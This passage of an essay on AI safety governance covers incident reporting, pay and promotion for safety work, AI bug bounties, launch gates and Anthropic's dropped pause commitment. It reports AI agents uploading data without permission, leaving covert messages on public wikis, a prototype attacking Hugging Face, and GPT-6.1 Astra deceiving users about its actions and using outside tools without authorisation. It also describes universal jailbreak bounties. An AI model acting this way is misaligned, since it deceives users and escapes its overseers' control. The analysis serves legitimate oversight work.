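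The six incidents also suggest that OpenAI has trouble detecting such behaviour. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest, in which a model uploaded data to a public file-hosting service without asking the user, happened in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months. If both are right, nobody noticed the October upload until March 2026 at the earliest.

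### Attackers, lawsuits and trade secrets

Companies have security reasons for keeping incidents private, since a detailed account of how a model failed may teach someone to make it fail again. Software companies have long dealt with this by telling the affected company first and publishing once it has had time to fix the flaw. OpenAI does the same when it finds flaws in other people's software, and its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* favours private channels and avoids public trackers by default. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

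Delaying disclosure helps less when no fix exists, as with many prompt injection attacks. In those cases, developers could receive the full report while the public gets an outline. But fear of helping attackers can't explain every decision to keep an incident private. For example, an attacker would have gained very little from knowing that OpenAI's agents had filled an abandoned wiki with messages.

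The fear of lawsuits is realistic. According to The Next Web, 15 states demanded that evidence be kept after the Hugging Face attack, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. Other industries protect incident reports but let courts see the underlying facts. Since 2005, US law has kept most reports that hospitals make to registered patient safety organisations out of lawsuits, but injured patients can still use their medical records to sue. The law could protect AI companies' incident reports in the same way and leave their logs available as evidence.

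Immunity from penalties would be harder to justify for AI companies than for pilots. A pilot shares the danger with the passengers and gains little from a mistake, whereas an AI company may profit from a risk that falls on strangers. Aviation's rule also excludes accidents. A similar rule for AI companies could cover test environments that a company set up wrongly and then fixed, but not an attack on another business.

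Concerns about trade secrets are the easiest objection to address by keeping reports confidential, though the public then can't scrutinise them. A useful warning seldom needs to include how the company trained the model. In the spring of 2026, "Our agents have been leaving each other messages on public wikis, so check your logs" would have been enough. Still, INPO had an easier task, because most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies with no reason to hide things from one another. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a detailed report could show a rival how far ahead the reporting company is.

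The most obvious gap in AI is the lack of a neutral body to receive reports, as NASA does in aviation. Reports now go to a regulator, to competitors, to the public or to the company that caused the problem. A neutral body could take reports of near misses from individual engineers as well as companies, investigate the important ones and alert other developers. It would need more analysts than NASA has had, because automated monitors can flag odd behaviour far faster than pilots can fill in forms.

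Reports from AI companies would also be much harder to anonymise. Thousands of American pilots might have climbed past an assigned altitude on a given day, so removing the name and flight number from a report protects the pilot fairly well. Only a handful of companies can run hundreds of frontier agents at once, so their engineers could probably guess which one had filed a report about an incident on that scale.

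## Paying and promoting people for safety work

A warning from another company helps only if somebody takes the time to check for the same fault. Engineers tend to spend their time on work that gets them paid and promoted, which in a technology company usually means new products. Safety work is harder to reward because success often means that nothing happens.

### The multitask problem

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* how a bonus for one part of a job can damage the rest. A bonus can make people work harder, but it also changes how they divide their attention. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on creative thinking.

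In the main version of the model, an hour's effort costs a worker the same whichever task it goes to, so the worker chooses the task that pays best. Suppose an engineer at an AI company can spend an hour on new features or on robustness. An hour on features adds $100 to the engineer's bonus. An hour on robustness prevents a flaw, for which the company gives a credit of $300, but anyone notices only one in five of the flaws prevented. On average the hour is worth:

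0.2 × $300 = $60

Employees spend their time on features, even though the company officially values a prevented flaw three times as much as an hour of feature work.

To reverse this, the credit multiplied by the chance of someone noticing must exceed $100. That requires a credit above $500 if the chance stays at one in five, or a chance above one in three if the credit stays at $300.

A one-in-five chance of a $500 bonus and a one-in-three chance of a $300 bonus both cost the company about $100 per hour of robustness work, but better detection has other advantages. The smaller, likelier bonus is less of a gamble, and employers have to compensate people for bearing risk. It also makes exaggerating a flaw less tempting. By noticing more flaws, the company also learns where else to look. Detection can take little work for ordinary bugs, because the engineer can attach a test that failed before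 the fix and passes after it. It would take far more work for a flaw such as a model behaving differently when it recognises that it is being tested, because nobody has a reliable method for detecting that.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage with no bonus can be best, even when part of the job is easy to measure. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. Another option is to put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that feature engineers earn bonuses and robustness engineers earn fixed salaries. But feature engineers would then have little reason to avoid creating flaws for their colleagues to find.

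Rules can create some of the same incentives as bonuses. Many Google services have an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure per quarter. A team that uses up its budget stops launching features until the service is reliable again, which gives feature engineers a reason to care about robustness. This suits frequent failures that are easy to count, but a team could stay within its budget for years without noticing a rare and catastrophic flaw.

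### Rewarding low incident counts

Since prevention is hard to see, a company may prefer to pay people for having few incidents. Suppose 20 incidents happen in a year and staff report 80% of them, so managers count 16. The company then introduces a bonus for low counts. The next year there are 20 incidents again, but staff report only 30%, so managers count 6. They see a fall of more than 60% and pay the bonus, although the company is no safer and has lost the chance to learn from ten incidents that staff would have reported at the earlier rate.

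The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, estimated in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates in 2010, while 14% rewarded behaviour such as suggesting improvements. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% rewarded low injury rates if customers had asked what their rates were, compared with 13% if customers had not. AI companies could come under the same pressure to reward low numbers if customers start to compare them by how many incidents they disclose.

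Several experts whom GAO interviewed thought that these bonuses discouraged reporting, especially of minor injuries that are easy to hide. GAO found only two studies that had tested this, and neither found an effect. However, both relied on workers' impressions of how often people reported injuries, and researchers can rarely check medical records for unreported injuries. The effect of penalties is better documented. A study of a large retail chain found evidence that drug tests after accidents deterred people from reporting minor injuries. Hidden incidents are therefore a plausible result of paying for low counts, but nobody has measured how common they are.

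The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), preferred rewards for taking part in safety work, such as identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists OSHA's modest examples, including T-shirts for safety committee members. In 2018 OSHA clarified that employers may pay for low injury rates if they also take steps to make sure workers feel free to report.

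### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. According to the US Government Accountability Office, workers there had received bonuses for low rates of injury and illness. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

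The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety (preventing accidents such as falls) from process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions). Managers' annual bonuses depended mainly on performance contracts, which set targets for profit, production, the environment and injuries, but had none for process safety until 2005. BP's executives took improving injury rates as a sign that the refineries were also controlling the risk of explosions.

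An AI company could make the same mistake by rewarding people for reducing offensive chatbot replies. That figure might improve every quarter, but it doesn't measure whether the company's agents can break out of a test environment.

Many workers at Texas City told the Baker panel that staff did not always report incidents, mostly because they feared punishment and believed nothing would change. The panel did not attribute this silence to bonuses, and its evidence is more useful on the timing of bonuses. Cutting maintenance saves money immediately, but the damage may not appear for years. Texas City had had eight plant managers in six years, so a manager could easily receive an annual bonus and leave before the damage appeared.

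The bonus for BP's chief executive was 40% lower for 2005 than for the year before, although BP had its best financial results ever. The panel inferred that the explosion was part of the reason. Bonuses for senior executives in refining and marketing averaged 13% less than those of their peers elsewhere in BP. The company also dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors. The panel could not conclude that BP had truly held refining's senior managers accountable.

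Five years later, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. The rig's owner, Transocean, still told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". When the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked for an explanation, Transocean (2011) described how it had calculated its executives' bonuses.

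Safety accounted for a quarter of each Transocean executive's target bonus, split equally between two measures. The first was the number of injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which counted a death as one case, the same as a cut that needed stitches. The second scored incidents by how bad they could have been, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death, with no higher score for an incident that could destroy a rig. The company narrowly missed its target on the first measure and beat it on the second, so the formula set the safety part of executives' bonuses at 115% of target.

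The directors on the pay committee thought this was too much. On the chief executive's recommendation, they paid nothing for the first measure, which reduced the safety payout to 67.4% of target. Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) put the chief executive's total bonus at $374,062. Under the plan's weights, roughly $140,000 of that came from safety. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reported that, after widespread news coverage, the executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

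Nothing in Transocean's letter suggests that staff hid injuries. Everyday work across its large fleet may have become safer, but the measures barely reflected catastrophic accidents. The committee's judgement also varied. It had paid nothing for safety in 2008 and no bonus in 2009 because of deaths in those years, yet it paid 44.8% of the target bonus for 2010.

### Microsoft's security bonuses

Microsoft has made the best-known recent attempt to tie pay to security. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the company's security culture was inadequate. That May, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority.

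From July 2024, Microsoft based one-third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses on security. All employees also had to discuss their contribution to security in performance reviews, and managers considered it when recommending rewards. For most staff, no fixed formula linked security to rewards, which made the system harder to game but also harder to predict.

Nadella asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year that ended in June 2024, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. The reduction was about 7% of his total pay, which still rose to $79 million because most of it was in shares.

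Nobody outside Microsoft has shown what its incentives achieved. The company introduced them alongside a repair programme that it said had occupied the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, so any improvement could have come from that work rather than from the bonuses. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix for a flaw proved incomplete. This doesn't show that the incentives had no effect, since there might have been more failures without them.

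Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) names security, quality and AI innovation as the company's three priorities and calls the first two "non-negotiable". Innovation is much easier to see than work on security and quality, so staff will believe those two are non-negotiable only if Microsoft notices and credits that work.

### Promotion

A promotion usually affects pay for longer than a bonus does, and it shows other staff which work the company values. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that the goals AI organisations set for their staff reward releases, growth and scaling, so shipping a product comes before reducing its risks. They base this argument on past disasters and other people's research, and do not measure promotions.

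A 2023 interview study by Sanna Ali and colleagues offers some direct support. The 25 interviewees, who worked on AI ethics in technology companies, struggled to get attention for ethics in organisations that revolved around product launches, and to show the value of their work to managers who relied on numbers. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they needed. People who work on ethics may notice such obstacles more than others do, but they are also best placed to describe them.

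Michael Lynch, a former Google engineer, described in 2018 how a promotion committee had turned him down. He had spent much of his time repairing an old data system and adding tests, and the committee couldn't see the effect of his work. He then began to choose projects by how they would look to the next committee. This is one person's account, but his incentives closely match those of the engineer whose robustness work goes unnoticed.

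A company could make promotion fairer by accepting different evidence for safety work, such as a flaw found before release, a test that other teams adopted, or a well-argued recommendation to delay a launch. The promotion committee would judge such a recommendation by what the candidate knew at the time, because otherwise someone who gave a sensible warning about a 10% risk would look wrong nine times out of ten.

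### Reserved computing power

Researchers at frontier developers also compete for computing power, which they need to run large experiments. A well-paid safety researcher who has to wait weeks for chips may move to a product team that gets them immediately.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team published some research, but in May 2024 both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

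Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the amount it promised would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the total grew. The pledge covered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so if that total had grown fivefold, the same amount would have been only 4% of it. According to Kahn's sources, it was also never clear how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. Outsiders could not check whether the company was ahead of or behind schedule.

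A more reliable pledge would state a share of current computing power, define what counts as safety research, and require someone outside the research division to publish the figures each quarter. The definition matters because much work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes models both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reach a generous target by relabelling what it already does. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics, a target that would raise the same problem.

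A fixed share can also waste chips. Some safety research needs few of them, and a team that has to use its allocation may run large experiments of little value. But if safety researchers have to request chips for every experiment, they will probably be turned down most often just before a launch, when everyone wants chips and safety results matter most.

### Bounties for security and safety flaws

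A bounty is a payment to outsiders who find a flaw. Bounties avoid much of the multitask problem because the company can ask for a demonstration before it pays. Security bounties cover familiar weaknesses, such as a way to read another customer's data, while safety bounties cover harmful behaviour by the model. Many safety bounties target jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden questions.

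| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security (from March 2025) | Exceptional security flaws | $100,000, up from $20,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 biology (from August 2025) | The first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten test questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, safeguards (May 2025) | A universal jailbreak that gets past its filters for dangerous weapons information | $25,000 |
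| Google, AI products (from October 2025) | Attacks that make an AI product take harmful actions or leak data | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft, Copilot (2025) | Serious security flaws in the assistant | $30,000 |

In March 2026 OpenAI added a public bounty for safety problems that its security programme did not cover. For example, it accepts prompt injections that hijack an agent if they work at least half the time. That condition excludes flukes, but also less reliable attacks that could still be dangerous.

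Total payouts for AI flaws have been small. Google said in October 2025 that it had paid researchers more than $430,000 over two years for flaws in its AI products. Microsoft paid $17 million in the year to June 2025, but that covered flaws in all its products. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack new filters, and 339 people took part. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000. The filters had withstood an earlier private trial, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to win up to $15,000. The full prize, which no one claimed, would have come to no more than $5 per hour of work.

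Anthropic still uses HackerOne, a company that manages bounties, to pay people who report flaws in its filters and security. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for its newest filters. This is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on how many skilled people tried and what they could earn. Someone with a working attack might also prefer to use or sell it rather than report it.

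Bounties have two limitations for AI. Outsiders usually can't test a model before its release, so a bounty would not have exposed the internal prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Some programmes also require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, as OpenAI's biology bounty did, so other developers may never learn of an attack that works on their models too.

### Equity as a counter-incentive

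AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares or similar stakes, which gain value when products succeed. Those gains can outweigh any safety bonus. In 2010, Transocean's chief executive stood to receive $225,000 for meeting his safety targets. His long-term award, mostly in share options and units tied to shareholder returns, had a target value of $5.4 million, 24 times as much.

Equity has little influence on an ordinary engineer's daily work, because one person among thousands can hardly move the share price. It matters more in decisions that visibly affect the company's value, such as whether to delay an important launch. If a delay cut that value by 5%, an engineer with $1 million in shares would lose $50,000 on paper. Colleagues who hold shares would lose money too, which may make objecting to the launch unpopular even if managers don't discourage it. Former staff can feel the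 same pressure if speaking out puts their equity at risk.

Shares also give people a reason to prevent disasters, since a serious accident could ruin the company. But shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, while the harm to others may be much greater. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 99% chance of gaining $10 billion from a launch, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe that bankrupts it and does $2 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders expect to gain $8.9 billion:

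0.99 × $10 billion − 0.01 × $100 billion = $8.9 billion

The expected harm to everyone else is $20 billion. A completely rational shareholder with no concern for other people would launch.

Share options add to the incentive to take risks, because their holders gain when the share price rises but lose nothing more once it falls below the option price. Adam Wowak and colleagues reported in 2015 that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have product safety problems. This association may arise because companies that take more risks prefer to pay in options, rather than because options cause the problems.

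Since the 2008 financial crisis, European and British rules have made banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for years and allowed them to reclaim money if serious problems emerge. The rules also bar banks from tying the pay of risk and compliance staff to the results of the business they oversee. An AI company could apply the same principle by paying the people who approve safety evidence mainly in cash rather than shares. But they would give up a large potential gain, so the company might have to offer high salaries to attract good people. Those who already hold shares would still have a financial interest in the launch.

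### Outcomes, activities and team results

Rewards for safety can depend on results, on what people do, or on how a group performs.

| Reward for | Example in an AI company | Advantage | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | A bonus for a year without serious incidents | Staff can choose the best method | Rewards luck and hidden incidents |
| Activities | Credit for reporting a near miss or fixing a flaw | Pays for work whose results may take years to appear | Trivial reports and easy fixes |
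| Team results | A shared bonus if the team fixes every serious red-team finding before launch | People help one another | Pressure to keep quiet; some members do little |

The little evidence that compares rewarding safe behaviour with rewarding low injury rates supports rewarding behaviour. A 2002 study of construction companies found fewer injuries where employers rewarded safe behaviour, but no effect where they rewarded low injury rates. The US Government Accountability Office, which reviewed this study and others, cautions that all the studies it found had weaknesses that prevent broad conclusions.

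People can game rewards for activities too. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI. If an AI company pays staff for each report of odd behaviour, an employee could use a model to generate hundreds in an afternoon. The company could give a small, fixed reward for any honest report and save larger rewards for problems that a reviewer confirms and somebody fixes. If it paid only for confirmed problems, an engineer with an unproven concern would have less reason to report it.

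Team rewards suit AI work because a safe release depends on many people, and it may be impossible to say who prevented a failure. But they can also spread pressure not to report problems. If one report costs a team of ten its bonus, the person who files it loses money for nine colleagues too. A team bonus for fixing known problems is safer than a bonus for having no problems, because each report then gives the team something it can be paid to fix.

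Companies can also punish people for hiding incidents rather than for the incidents themselves. Paul O'Neill, who ran the aluminium company Alcoa from 1987 to 1999, dismissed a senior executive after a plant in Mexico failed to tell headquarters that fumes had made workers ill. The plant had dealt with the problem, but other plants had lost the chance to learn from it. A rule like this depends on people knowing what they have to report, which is harder to judge for problems with AI models than for illness among workers.

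### Does pay displace concern for safety?

Some psychologists argue that paying people for something they already care about can weaken their own motivation. In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments and found that expected, tangible rewards made people less likely to continue with an interesting task once the rewards stopped. Praise had the opposite effect, at least among university students. In a 2000 study, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini asked some Israeli day-care centres to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, perhaps because they saw the fine as a price, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

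By analogy, a safety researcher who used to report every worrying result out of conscience might start to consider whether the bonus justified the effort of reporting a particular one. Staff could also come to think that safety is the responsibility only of those paid to work on it. These effects would be especially damaging in AI, where many people choose safety work because they fear what the technology could do.

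There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen on a large scale. Most of the experiments involved brief tasks, such as puzzles, and people at work already expect to be paid. In 2014, Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues combined studies with more than 200,000 participants and found that people's own motivation still predicted their performance when they also had incentives. Incentives better predicted how much people did, while their own motivation better predicted how well they did it. That suggests paying for countable tasks, such as writing regression tests, but being more careful about tying pay to judgements of whether a model is safe.

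Offering promotion may be less risky than paying piece rates. In an experiment in Zambia, Nava Ashraf and colleagues advertised a health job in some districts as a way to serve the community and in others as the start of a career. The people recruited with the career message cared as much about their communities as the other recruits and made 29% more household visits. An AI company might attract more capable people to safety work by offering good career prospects, without losing those who care most.

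If a company already rewards launches, leaving pay unchanged can also weaken people's motivation to do safety work. A safety researcher who sees product colleagues promoted faster may conclude that managers don't mean what they say about safety. The case against bonuses for individual safety reports is therefore much stronger than the case against giving people who do safety work the same salaries and promotion prospects as product staff.

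## Who can delay or stop a launch

A company can pay an engineer well for finding a flaw and still release the model without fixing it. Raising a concern changes the outcome only if someone who can stop the work has to respond. Thiokol engineers warned the right people the night before Challenger launched, and OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert on 27 June 2026. The work continued in both cases because nobody had to show that continuing was safe.

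### Toyota, the airlines and NASA

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who sees a defect or can't finish a task in time pulls a cord. This sets off a light and a tune to alert the team leader, but the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area, usually within a minute. If the leader fixes the problem by then, a second pull cancels the alert. Otherwise the line stops. A suspicion is enough reason to pull the cord, and the leader can overrule the worker only after coming to look.

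General Motors ran its plant in Fremont, California, on the opposite principle, that the line must never stop, and built some of its worst cars there. It closed the plant in 1982. Two years later Toyota and GM reopened it together, rehired much of the old workforce and installed the cord, and the plant's quality soon came close to that of Toyota's factories in Japan. The cord was one of many changes. Toyota also reorganised the work into small teams, whose leaders had time to respond when somebody pulled the cord.

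A scheduled US airline flight can't leave until both the captain and a dispatcher, who plans the route and fuel from the ground, have signed its release. Under federal rules, they may sign only if they both believe the flight can be made safely, based on the weather, the fuel, the route and the state of the aircraft. A manager who disagrees with a refusal can't order the flight to leave, but can look for another licensed captain or dispatcher who thinks it is safe. In an emergency in the air, the captain makes the final decision.

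NASA's design came out of its second shuttle disaster, the loss of Columbia in February 2003. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven people on board, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to it. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers turned them down. The accident board found that the same managers were responsible for the schedule, the budget and the technical requirements, so they could waive a requirement to protect the schedule. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control the requirements, approve every waiver, get its funding from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

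NASA now has such authorities for engineering, safety and health. If one of them disagrees with a project manager, each side takes the dispute up its own chain of command, and the administrator has the final say. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery, because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, so the danger was mainly to the vehicle. The two officials accepted this reasoning about the crew and did not appeal. Discovery flew safely, though one safe flight doesn't prove Griffin right. The public knew who had objected, why, and who had taken responsibility.

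Toyota can let any worker stop the production line because most stops cost very little. Delaying the launch of an AI model costs far more, so AI companies give fewer people the power to do it and ask for more evidence.

### A launch gate, step by step

OpenAI has published enough about its launch gate to follow a model through it.

1. **Risk threshold.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model that reaches the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.
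2. **Test results.** Staff run automated tests that approximate the danger. Some results can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but none of these tests can prove that it has. OpenAI therefore adds evidence such as red-teaming by experts and reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment".
3. **Written safety argument.** OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.
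4. **Internal review.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.
5. **Executive decision.** OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
6. **Board oversight.** The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. When OpenAI gave the committee its present role in 2024, it said that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

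In August 2026, the first two steps led OpenAI to slow development of its forthcoming model Astra and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted the company as saying it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The decision reversed the burden of proof that the Thiokol engineers had faced, since a lack of evidence that Astra was safe was enough to delay it. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, and it released GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards with additional safeguards.

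The written argument is less developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says the company is still working towards safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power. It also proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would move part of the gate earlier, which matters because a launch gate doesn't cover models that nobody intends to launch, such as the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

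OpenAI now has something closer to Toyota's cord during training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, under the company's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together, and these teams do not need an executive's agreement to pause the activity.

### Who has the final say

| Developer | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who stands above them |
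|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Internal teams and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve | The board, which receives reports of breaches and approves changes to the policy |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Internal safety specialists | An "appropriate" corporate governance body | Not specified |
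| Microsoft (2025 framework) | Staff who assess the model and recommend safeguards | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, and under the Preparedness Framework the company's leaders may decide without waiting for it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power, because a release can't go ahead without that person's approval. But neither arrangement has the independence the Columbia board wanted. OpenAI's leaders appoint the advisory group's members, and the first two people to serve as Anthropic's officer were co-founders with a large financial interest in the company's success.

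OpenAI's board committee comes closest to NASA's technical authority, because it belongs to the non-profit foundation rather than to the company's management. However, its members are part-time and depend on staff to tell them what the tests found, so they can ask hard questions about a written argument but will struggle to notice what it leaves out.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75%. The median score for governance as a whole was 20%, though a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 75%. Some of the frameworks have changed since then, and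 the scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they did. Still, naming the person who can refuse a launch takes a company very little effort and requires no scientific advances.

Reviewers also need staff to produce the evidence they review. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the team still existed.

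### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched earlier that month. OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. However, it was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain said OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour, Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays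 latest model over security concerns*.

The decision shows that researchers' concerns can stop a launch at OpenAI a few weeks before the planned date. It also shows that the company will hold back a model for behaving badly as well as for having dangerous abilities. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

However, this may not have been a very hard test of the gate. A model that misleads its users and exceeds their instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back. Customers could keep using the earlier Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, only weeks after the date it had planned for the abandoned version. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to look responsible. None of this means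 that the safety concerns were a pretext. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that put other people at risk, with no replacement nearly ready.

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI did not say what the bar was. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes loss-of-control risks, including deception, in words rather than numbers, and calls most of those descriptions exploratory. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was than its predecessor, or whether OpenAI had released earlier models with similar declines. The public accounts don't show what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether the board committee took part, or whether anyone argued for release. NASA was far more open on all these points about Discovery in 2006.

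OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If they can see future launch decisions as well as the models, they could report whether those decisions followed from the evidence.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

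In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still said it would delay development if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

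Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the best state-backed hackers. It replaced the old commitment with a promise of regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

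Anthropic's explanation shows signs of both learning and drift under the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed for revised safety policies. Anthropic learned by trying that thresholds are hard to measure, but this is a reason to improve the thresholds or widen the safety margins. Only its argument about competitors directly justifies removing the pause.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. The center accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the statement's organisers cited the February decision. By 24 November the center had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people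 who want AI to develop faster, so presumably not all of them wanted Anthropic to pause.

### Can one company afford to stop alone?

Anthropic argues that when a careful company stops, its customers, and perhaps its best researchers, move to competitors. The least careful developers then set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer study the most advanced models or show that a safer one can sell. Governments also listen less to a company that has fallen behind. If the danger comes from the technology as a whole, one firm's absence may do little to reduce that danger.

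Critics answer that every developer can make this argument, and if all of them accept it, nobody stops. A promise to pause was valuable because it would apply when pausing would hurt the company. It also gave governments evidence that a leading company considered a pause feasible. Anthropic's remaining promise applies only if the company itself judges that it is ahead and that the risk is significant, so it could always find a reason to continue.

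A made-up example shows where they disagree. Imagine three developers, one with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and two with a 2% chance each. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99 × 0.98² ≈ 4.9%

If the careful developer stops and the others carry on as before, the overall risk falls to about 4.0%. Stopping makes the world more dangerous only if it raises each rival's risk by more than about a quarter, to above 2.5%. Anthropic has to believe that its presence restrains competitors by at least that much, through its research, its example or its influence on the law. Its critics can point out that its presence may also make competitors hurry, and nobody has measured either effect.

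OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that a leading AI developer can survive a pause of a few weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). In late September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again. It described the cost as high, yet it launched two versions of Astra that autumn and remained one of the leading developers. This is weak evidence about a pause of a year, or about a smaller company that depends on its next model to raise money.

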